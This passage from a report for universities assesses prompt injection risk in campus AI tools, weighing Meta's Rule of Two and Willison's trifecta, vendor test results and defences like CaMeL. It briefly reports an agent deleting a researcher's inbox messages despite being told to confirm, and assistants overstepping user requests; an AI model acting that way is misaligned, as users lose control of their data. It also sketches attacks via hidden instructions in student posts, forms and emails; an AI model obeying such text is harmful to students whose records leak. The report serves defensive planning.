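Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a person's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. To prevent this, a developer could let the bot read mail from trusted senders only (removing A), block its access to real private data (removing B), or have a person approve each draft unless the recipient is trusted (restricting C). Meta also allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the open web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

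Removing A is harder at a university than in Meta's example, where the trusted senders are close friends. An admissions office has to read mail from strangers. An internal address is not much of a guarantee that a message is safe either, as Barracuda's phishing example showed.

### A tool that changes records but sends nothing out

Suppose a registry assistant reads forms that students upload and then updates their enrolment status. It passes the trifecta test because it has no outward channel: it can't send mail, load images or make web requests. But it has all three properties in the Rule of Two, since it reads students' text, can access a sensitive system and can change that system. Meta would therefore want a person to approve the updates.

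Meta's answer is better here. A student who hid an instruction in a form might get a hold lifted from their account without any data leaving the university. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, agrees that the trifecta covers only data theft and that "changing state" fills the gap.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that any injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or let untrusted content trigger something outside the agent's granted abilities. The trifecta deals with the first kind of harm. The second description is a little too narrow for a university, because the harmful action is often one the tool is allowed to take. For example, the registry assistant is supposed to update enrolment status, and an attack can make it do so for a student who doesn't qualify.

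Willison soon found a problem with the Rule of Two as well. Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy inputs and can change state can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

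With this reply the rule holds, but it is less simple than it looks. If a tool can write to a system that matters, it already has B and C, so the only remaining question is whether untrusted text can reach it. Teaching slides from UT Austin start from this simpler pairing and describe every attack as an untrusted source joined to a dangerous action. It is harder to decide which systems matter. Student records clearly do, and a course calendar can too, because an injection could move the deadline for a final project. It's safer to count any system where a wrong entry could affect a student's result, money or access.

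### What both rules leave out

Neither rule covers an assistant that only misleads its reader. In the invented financial aid case, the assistant changes no record and sends nothing out, but it writes one false sentence and the officer acts on it. Meta lists misinformation in a response among the outcomes its rule doesn't prevent. This limit matters on a campus because staff use AI summaries and draft marks to make decisions about people.

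The Rule of Two also counts properties only within a session, but some tools carry information from one session to the next. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a laboratory benchmark for agents with memory, splits an attack across sessions. In one session, the agent reads an instruction in outside content and may save it as a standing rule. In a later session, that content is gone and the user makes a legitimate request, but the agent may still apply the rule. Each session could satisfy the Rule of Two on its own.

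Attacks can persist in saved files as well as in memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) reports laboratory tests in which several add-on "skills" together attacked an agent through files it kept between sessions. The attacks succeeded in between 46.7% and 77.4% of runs, depending on the model and setup. In 53% of the 1,890 runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Clearing the chat history did not necessarily help, because the files remained. The tests assume that harmful skills are already installed, which the sender of an email usually cannot arrange.

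*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that a saved malicious instruction has to compete with everything else the agent has saved, so it may not influence the agent's later behaviour. Still, the inventory should treat anything a tool saved after reading untrusted content as untrusted.

### Five tools ranked

Both rules give a yes or no answer, but a university with dozens of tools also needs to decide which to work on first. One workable scheme has three levels. A tool ranks high if untrusted text can enter a session that includes other people's private records or access to an important system, and the tool can also send data out or change something. It ranks middle if it doesn't meet those conditions but an injection could still corrupt something the university is accountable for, such as a mark. All other tools rank low.

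The scheme ranks each tool as if it had no approval buttons. This is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, but Meta itself says that a compliant design can fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

| Tool | Whose text it reads | What it holds | What it can change or send | Acts with the rights of | Rank | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public catalogue chatbot | Any visitor; web staff | Published pages | Replies only | Its own account, with no access to records | Low | Check that it searches published pages only |
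| Programming tutor | Students, and whoever wrote the code they paste in | Course files, perhaps with model solutions | Replies only | An account for that course | Middle | Take the solutions out of its files |
| Essay grader | The students it grades | Essays and the marking guide | Draft marks and comments | The teacher | Middle | Have a teacher decide and enter every mark |
| Staff mail assistant | Anyone who can send an email | The user's mail and files | Mail, and replies with links or images | The member of staff | High | Keep outside mail out of searches that open internal files |
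| Course agent | Every student who posts in the course | Student data from the teacher's courses | Due dates, course pages, messages to students | The teacher | High (hypothetical attack route) | Require approval of each separate step after it reads student posts |

The catalogue chatbot ranks low because it has no private data to leak. A visitor may get it to write something embarrassing, but that's about the worst that could happen. It would rank higher if the admissions office connected it to applicant files so that it could answer questions like "Has my transcript arrived?"

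The trifecta needs adapting for the tutor. Willison writes for users who want to protect their own data, so he looks for channels that send data away from the user. When a student attacks the tutor, the attacker is the user, so the chat window is the outward channel. If the tutor can open the model solutions, all three parts of the trifecta are present. The tutor still ranks only in the middle because an attack would expose one assignment's answers and no private records.

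The grader's rank depends on who enters the mark. If the tool posts marks by itself, its rank rises to high, because it changes an important system based on text written by the student being graded, who has the most to gain. The choice of model also matters. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found in about 40,000 laboratory trials that simple injections had negligible effects on most frontier models, but that older and smaller models were highly susceptible.

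The mail assistant is like Email-Bot with access to a university's files, and researchers have demonstrated the whole attack on live Copilot products. An office that has to let the assistant read outside mail can instead start by reducing the number of internal files it can open.

The attack on the course agent is hypothetical, since there appears to be no public injection test of Instructure's IgniteAI Agent, the closest product to this row. A student would put an instruction in a discussion post, and the teacher would later ask the agent to go through the discussion and message everyone who had fallen behind. The agent might then follow the student's instruction and use the teacher's rights to give that student an extension, or include another student's results in a message. The attacker wouldn't need an outside server to receive the data, because it would arrive in a Canvas message.

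Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video* shows how far such an attack could reach. The agent can see all of the teacher's courses, including old ones, even when only one is open, and it sends messages under the teacher's name. But it stops for approval at every step, so the attack fails if the teacher reads each request properly. Under Meta's rule that could be enough. However, the presenter calls this routine "a lot of babysitting", and Instructure is working on a single approval for a whole batch of actions. A teacher who has approved many harmless steps may stop reading the requests, and with batch approval they might miss a harmful step in a long plan.

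Other AI tools can read the same posts at much lower risk. Harvard DCE's *Canvas* (2026) describes a dashboard for continuing education courses that flags how relevant and thoughtful student posts are. A student might still manipulate the tool into giving a flattering flag, but only staff see the flags, which do not change grades, so the dashboard belongs in the middle of the ranking at most.

Government security agencies would be stricter about both high-ranking tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out any agent that handles student records with a teacher's permissions. Universities that go ahead anyway should at least have somebody senior review the tool's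 row in the inventory and accept the risk in writing.

### How rankings fail

A tool's rank reflects what it could do when it was assessed. New connectors are the most likely reason for a rank to become wrong, because a user can often add one in a minute. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI assistants to other software. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined MCP servers, the programs that provide these connections. It found 121 that could take in outside content, 149 that could reach private data and 89 that could send data over a network, but only two that could do all three. A user can still get all three abilities by installing two or three servers, so vetting each server separately can miss the combination.

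A connector can also reach data it has no direct access to. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates a weather connector that obtained banking data by sending instructions to the assistant, which had access to the bank. On a campus, a harmless-looking timetable connector could in principle reach a mailbox in the same way.

Suppliers change tools too. Instructure said in its demonstration that it was building MCP connections with selected partners, planned to add file uploads, and was discussing memory that lasts between conversations. Each would alter the course agent's row without the university buying anything new. The model behind the agent had also changed since the March release notes, to Claude Haiku 4.5. A yearly review would be too slow to catch such changes, so the owner should redo the row whenever the supplier adds a feature or someone adds a connector. Administrators should also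 stop users from adding connectors to high-ranking tools.

A shared folder can make a tool's rank wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the finance office has an assistant that reads only internal files, and the inventory records no untrusted content, but one of its folders is open to the whole campus. If everyone can add files, any student can write text that the assistant will read. If everyone can only view them, other people's assistants may retrieve finance documents that their users didn't know they could open. The person filling in the row should therefore check the folder's sharing settings, for both writing and reading, rather than rely on its name or the department that created it.

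Suppliers describe some tools as "read only", which usually means that the tool can't alter records. That restriction is useful, but data may still be able to leave, as it did through images in some of the Copilot attacks. A read-only assistant that searches student files, reads outside mail and displays images has the whole trifecta and ranks high. Before accepting the label, the university should ask the supplier whether replies can load images, show links or fetch web pages, and then try each one on a test account.

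## Choosing models and suppliers

The ranking scheme assumes that any model will sometimes follow an injected instruction. Some models do so much more often than others, but a university rarely chooses the model. It buys a product from a supplier, who chooses the model and can replace it later. The university therefore needs to know how developers harden their models against injection, what the published test results mean, and what to get from the supplier in writing.

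### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

OpenAI's ranking of roles, with system settings at the top and tool results at the bottom, developed from *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on conversations that contained instructions at several levels. The model learned to follow lower-level instructions that were compatible with the higher ones, such as a user asking a tutor to reply in Spanish. When the two conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction inside a web page or tool result as a conflict. The trained model resisted more attacks, including some kinds it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

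A ranking helps only if the software gives each piece of text the right rank. If a lecturer copies a student's essay into the chat box and asks for comments, the essay becomes part of the lecturer's message, and any instruction the student hid in it gets the lecturer's rank.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built something close to the two channels Willison had hoped for in 2022. Their software puts the developer's instruction and the outside text in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved marker tokens, and removes anything in the outside text that imitates a marker. They then trained the model on examples where the outside text contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. Engineers can make the separation and filtering reliable because they are ordinary software, but the model still has to learn to ignore instructions in the outside text, because the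 same network processes both parts. In their tests, attacks written by hand almost never worked, but a computer-optimised attack still succeeded more than half the time.

*SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), keeps the separate parts but changes the training. Each training example pairs an input containing an injection, x, with a good answer, y⁺, that does what the user asked and a bad answer, y⁻, that follows the injection. Training increases log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x) relative to the original model. SecAlign therefore trains the model to avoid the wrong answer as well as to give the right one, while StruQ trains it only on the right one. In the original tests, optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, though attackers who adapted to the defence have since done much better.

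The formula also shows why this training can't give a guarantee. The difference can become very large without the probability of the bad answer reaching zero, and training increases the difference only on the examples and on inputs the model treats as similar, while an attacker can choose any input. The other two methods can't give a guarantee either, since they also work by changing what the model is likely to write.

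### One model, five results

Model makers publish their prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is detailed enough to show how much a result depends on the test. All of these results come from laboratory tests.

| Task | Attacks | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
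|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, coding and computer use, 37 scenarios | Fixed, from public competitions | Up to 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Fixed, developed against an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
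| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | Automated attacker, trained for longer | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |

The security company Gray Swan created the test in the first row with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The test used 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Their goals included leaking private data, destroying data and making unwanted payments. In tool use, the closest of the three tasks to a mail assistant's work, the attack success rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks were in computer use, where the model operates a screen as a person would.

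A low score against fixed attacks may only mean that the model has learned to recognise them, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security". Shade, the automated attacker in the last three rows, is harder to resist because it refines its attacks on the test scenarios. In the coding tests, though, Shade is only partly adaptive, because it refined its attacks against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against Fable 5.1.

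Anthropic considers these conditions generous to the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the exact set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That reasoning is fair for a stranger emailing the registry, but less convincing for a student who uses the same AI course tutor every week and can try a new wording each time.

The coding results also depend on which model answered. Anthropic runs filters on Fable 5.1 to stop people misusing it for hacking, and when a filter triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the last test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including all those where an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

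A customer can ask for one model and get an answer from another with different weaknesses. The results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune when it answers requests itself. Shade had practised on older models, and the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest may have been easier to resist.

### Results for OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI's August 2026 figures report direct and indirect injection separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, generated those attacks. Indirect attacks, which can arrive in material such as emails and uploaded files, succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average. The indirect rates for two related models, Terra and Luna,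 were 3.32% and 2.94%.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. A supplier selling a mail assistant could truthfully quote the first figure, but buyers would learn very little from it about the danger from a stranger's email.

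Even a 2.87% success rate is high when an attacker can send more emails for free. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation overstates the risk for some tasks and understates it for others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, for example, Claude Opus 5 failed five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five failures were in the same scenario. An average can be low even when an attacker can break one task repeatedly, and a university would want to know whether that task resembles its own.

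In a Gray Swan comparison published by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models not made by Anthropic, with a 9.2% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. For the newer Gemini 4, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against the version called Carbon, though PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in advertising how hard its test is. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant, but harder attacks have still succeeded against it.

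Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol are no longer the latest models. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The older results give an idea of the size of the problem, but they do not measure the new models, so a university buying a product that runs on a new model should get the figures for that version. These can be hard to find because system cards put them in different sections. The Fable 5.2 card covers injection under agentic safety, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers it under robustness, next to jailbreaks.

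### Why the figures rarely compare

Comparing Anthropic's 2.64% for Fable 5.1 in a browser with OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol does not show which model is safer for reading student email, because the companies tested them differently. Anthropic used attacks developed against an older Claude model and made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios, with its injection safeguards turned off. OpenAI used its own attacks on its own set of tasks.

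Results for a single model can vary just as widely, so a supplier could truthfully quote either a very low or a very high attack success rate. In February 2026, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

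The Gray Swan benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison because it uses the same attacks on models from several makers. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards but with other filters on, and Anthropic understands that Gray Swan reached the other makers' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra protection. Anthropic also left out models that people had attacked in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. That seems reasonable, and it means a missing model is not necessarily weak. The gap between 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 24% or more for most other makers' models is probably too wide for these differences to explain, but a gap of a few points would mean much less.

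Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the company's results for 78 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Its most prominent scores are for dangers other than prompt injection, such as cheating on tasks and helping with chemical weapons. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% for chemical misuse, for instance, measures jailbreaking, so a supplier can't use it to show that the model resists instructions hidden in email.

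### The model a campus actually gets

All of this may be irrelevant if the product runs a different model. Instructure has moved its IgniteAI Agent to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a Canvas administrator can't use the Fable 5.1 results to assess it.

Suppliers have good reason to use small models, which are cheaper and faster, since a quiz generator hardly needs the best model available. But size and price don't reliably predict how well a model resists prompt injection. Older and smaller models have often done worse against simple injections, as in the grading trials by Wanjura and colleagues. Yet Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line than Fable, let through only 0.28% of attacks in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, about a tenth of the rate for Fable 5.1. The university therefore needs a test result for the exact model in the product.

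A university also needs to know which safeguards come with the model. In a test inside Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork, no browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 when Anthropic added a check on incoming text and another on the model's actions. Another company that builds on the same model may have weaker checks or none.

### What to ask a supplier

Many universities already send suppliers the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a security questionnaire from EDUCAUSE, the American association for university technology, and its partners. Version 4, released in 2025, added questions about AI. The questions cover whether the university can turn AI features off, whether the supplier can disable them quickly in an incident, and whether logs record the user, date and action. For language models, they also cover whether the supplier limits the model's privileges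 by default and whether a person has to approve its actions.

These are good questions, and they fit the concerns behind Meta's Rule of Two. The weakness is that a supplier can answer yes to most of them without giving any detail. "We limit privileges" could describe a tool that reads one course or one that reads every mailbox. A university should send the current version of HECVAT, since EDUCAUSE revises it, and add some questions of its own:

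- Which model answers each request, and can another model take over? The supplier should name the exact version and agree to give notice before changing it.
- Where does text from students and strangers go in the model's input? If the product puts a discussion post in the same message as the teacher's request, it throws away much of the benefit of the maker's training.
- Who tested the finished product against indirect injection, and when? A useful answer includes the number of attempts, whether the attacks adapted, which safeguards were on, and how many scenarios failed at least once. The model maker's system card is not a test of the product.
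- What can administrators switch off separately? They may need to block outside mail, images, web requests or memory while leaving the rest running. If there is only one switch, they will hesitate to use it in the middle of term.
- What will the logs contain? A record that someone asked a question on Tuesday would not have exposed EchoLeak. Investigators need to see what the tool retrieved, which functions it called and where it sent data, and they need to be able to export those records.
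- How soon will the supplier fix a reported flaw and tell its customers? Microsoft took months over some of the Copilot flaws. The contract can require early notice in confidence, even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

A lawyer should review the liability terms, because terms written for ordinary break-ins may not cover prompt injection. In an injection attack, the supplier's servers can work as designed, the user can have a valid account, and the data can leave through a permitted feature. A supplier might argue that no security breach occurred, or that the university is responsible because a student wrote the malicious text. The contract should define an incident by its result, such as private records reaching someone with no right to them. It should also state who pays for the investigation, for notifying the people affected and for any claims. Suppliers often cap their liability at about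 a year's fees, which may be far less than the cost of a leak from a system holding every student's records.

The breach of Canvas in May 2026 showed how many institutions can depend on one supplier, although it was not a prompt injection attack. In such an attack, a hidden instruction that works on a course agent at one university may well work at others that run the same model with the same default settings, and none of these universities can fix the flaw. Large customers and university consortia have the best chance of getting stronger terms. A small college may have to accept the standard contract, but it can still leave the riskiest features off and check before term starts that its courses run without them.

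## Limiting what an assistant can reach and do

A university can reduce the harm from a successful injection by limiting what the assistant can open, change or send. Better models and tougher contracts make successful injections rarer, but an attacker who fails can usually send another email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, but they think an agent built for one job can.

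Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limits. A line in the system prompt forbidding the model to open other students' files is only more text in its input, and an injection can override it. Instructions can also fail without an attack. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway. A mail system that refused the deletions would have protected her messages whatever the agent did.

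Five measures do most of this work. Each weakens one of the ingredients that Willison's trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two warn against combining.

### Fewer files, and access checks in ordinary code

An assistant like Copilot can search whatever its user can open, which is often more than anyone intended. People keep their old access when they change offices, or share a folder with the whole campus temporarily and forget to remove access. This did less harm when a person had to go looking for the files, but retrieval can now bring them up in answer to an ordinary question.

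Removing excess access limits what an injection can steal, though it doesn't stop the injection itself. If an admissions officer's account can't open the folder of disciplinary cases, an attacker can't extract them by emailing that officer. The university can do this without its supplier, and it also helps against stolen passwords. Folder owners will have to do some tedious reviewing, and some staff will lose access they turn out to need. The best places to start are folders open to the whole campus and the accounts of people who use high-ranking tools.

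Permissions don't protect student records if the tool bypasses them. A chatbot might look up records through a special account that can read every student's file, relying on the model to request the right one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this weakness in a shop's chatbot, which a customer could manipulate into revealing someone else's order. One of their remedies is for the software to block access to anyone else's data for the whole session. On a campus, the software would send the student's sign-in with each query, and the records system would check it as if the student were using the website. Whatever student number the model requested, it could get only the signed-in student's record.

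This requires little from users beyond signing in. If the university buys the product, only the supplier can build this in, but the university can check that it works by using two test accounts.

Assistants used by staff need a further limit, because an injected instruction in an adviser's assistant runs with the adviser's access rights, which may cover several hundred students. For each task, the code should narrow access to the one student concerned and the fields the task requires. In a booking assistant described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the agent can read free times in a calendar but not event descriptions. This keeps private appointments out of the model's input, along with any injections that other people have written into the descriptions.

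### Keeping outside mail away from sensitive tasks

If an assistant excludes outside email when it searches internal files, attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak fail at the start, whatever route the attacker has found for sending data out. But staff can no longer use the assistant to combine the two kinds of material. A research office, for instance, couldn't ask it to compare a funder's email with an internal budget. Someone would have to open the email and copy the figures across.

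Only the supplier can build such a filter into a product's search. Microsoft reportedly added options of this kind to Copilot after EchoLeak. If a product has no such filter, a university can divide the work between accounts. A shared mailbox could receive public enquiries, with an assistant that can open only published pages. Staff who handle confidential files would then use an assistant without mail search, a feature some of them will badly miss.

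A filter that accepts email by the sender's domain also accepts email from every student. That may be acceptable for the finance office, but in a registry, students are the people most likely to want a record changed. A colleague can also forward a stranger's email, which then arrives from an internal address. Each office therefore has to decide whose text counts as outside.

Staff can lower the risk a little by making precise requests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped laboratory tasks by how much the user left open. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. A request such as "deal with my inbox" is therefore riskier than "list the students who asked for a meeting this week".

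### Closing outward channels

If an injection reaches private data, the attacker still has to get the data out. The tool can block images from outside addresses, show links as plain text, make no live web requests and run code without a network connection. It has to do all of these, because an attacker needs only one way out, and the three ReLeak attacks each used a different one.

OpenAI sells a version of this called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. An injection may still make the model look up an address containing stolen text, but the attacker's server never receives the request. The restriction is a fixed rule in the software, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

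Lockdown Mode covers ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. Administrators turn it on by creating a role and assigning people to it, according to SecurityBrief UK. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads among the disabled functions. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. At a university, it would suit the registry or the counselling service better than a history lecturer who uses ChatGPT to search the web.

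With Lockdown Mode on, an injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Connected apps can also have their own network access, so administrators have to choose which apps to allow and what each may do, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). If they allow an app that sends email, an attacker can use it to get data out.

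For most cloud products, only the supplier can close these channels. A campus firewall is little help, because the supplier's servers often make the final request, as Teams did in EchoLeak. A university that builds its own tool can set its own limits, including a list of addresses the tool may email.

### Requiring approval, and why people approve by habit

The university can't block actions that an assistant needs to do its job, such as changing a calendar to book appointments. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve any action that sends information, alters a record or deletes something. The supplier has to build this approval step into the product, and the university can then decide which actions need it, if the settings allow.

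Beurer-Kellner et al. advise against exempting messages to coworkers from user approval, because an injected message could ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. They also point out that an attacker can encode data in invisible characters, so that even a careful reader could approve a leak.

Most people do not read approval requests carefully enough to catch a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

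Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to support replacing most approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. In real use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that customers approve them carelessly.

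Yan's study is closer to university office work. In it, 113 participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. About a third let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

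This study had no attacker, and the screen described each action in plain language. An attacker who disguises the request might well do better.

Asking users for approval less often may not help, because fewer requests did not make people more careful in another of Yan's results. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't say why.

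Interviews and user reports also suggest that people sometimes approve an agent's requests without checking them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the check when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the command would do to the files.

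So approval works best as the last check on a small number of actions, combined with firm limits. The approval request should name the recipient and the person whose data is involved, and show which details came from untrusted text. *Trident* (2026), which describes an agent design of the same name, adds a rule that approval cannot override. If the administrator has limited payments to known suppliers, the agent can't pay anyone else, even if the user approves. A university could restrict messages containing student records in the same way.

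People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes and 3% of the single commands. Many of those rejected plans must reflect ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, so the higher rate doesn't show that people would spot an attack. A plan also protects the user only if the agent makes it before reading untrusted text, because otherwise the plan may already include the attacker's step.

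### Separating the reader from the planner

Several designs build on that order of events. In one, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of actions from the user's request alone. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the head of department, it plans to read the calendar and then email that person. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

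A stricter design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The reader, or quarantined model, processes that text and has no tools, so an attacker who takes it over can only control what it writes.

The reader's answer must not carry the injection to the planner. One solution is to restrict the answer to a fixed data type, such as a number or a choice from a short list. *L3M* (2026) gives an example from software maintenance, where anyone can write a bug report. The reader checks whether a report describes a certain kind of fault, and ordinary code converts its reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, or a failure to reply, becomes "unclear". An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but cannot pass any other text to the planner.

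When a task needs free text, such as a summary to put in an email, the software can store the text under a label and give the planner only the label. The planner, which never reads the text, can then direct the software to insert it in a message.

This protects the planner but not whoever receives the message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case where the reader has both an email and some private notes. An injection in the email makes the reader quote the notes in its draft reply, and the planner's program sends the draft as planned, so the attacker doesn't need to control a tool. The reader should therefore receive only the text it has to read, with no private material beside it.

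Beurer-Kellner and colleagues extend the idea to large batches by giving each document its own reader. Instructions injected into one CV can then inflate that CV's score but can't lower anyone else's. For simple services, they suggest that the model only choose from a fixed list of actions and never see the results. A public chatbot that directs visitors to the right web page could work this way.

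None of this helps much when the user is the attacker, because the planner trusts the user's request. For that case, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the user's words from the input before the model writes its answer. A library chatbot could turn a question into a catalogue search, discard the question and describe only the search results. The answers would be less tailored, but the model would write them without seeing a student's injection.

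Suppliers may use these terms differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) uses "planner" to mean the part that reads untrusted text. A buyer should ask which component reads the email and which one can act.

### CaMeL and its cost in finished tasks

The best-known system built on this separation is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2025. Its planner writes a short program from the user's request before anything reads the data. Ordinary software runs the program and calls a reader when it needs something from untrusted text. The software also tracks where each value came from and, before each action, checks a policy on which values may go where. A policy could allow a transcript to go to the student it belongs to, but not to an address that the reader found in an email.

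Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a laboratory benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work, with injections hidden in the material the agent reads. In the results below, CaMeL stopped every attack but finished far fewer tasks. The completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Source |
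|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% | *Trident* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% | *Trident* |

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's published GPT-4o results, so *Indirect Prompt Injections* uses the published figures. The other two rows come from tests reported in *Trident*, which presents a rival design.

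With Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL reduced task completion by 40 percentage points with no measurable security benefit, because the model already resisted every attack. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for using weak attacks. When the *Trident* tests placed injections inside content that the task required, 12.9% succeeded against undefended Sonnet 4.5 and none succeeded against CaMeL. A zero success rate against CaMeL is also more trustworthy than one against a model alone, because CaMeL relies on checks in code rather than on recognising familiar attacks.

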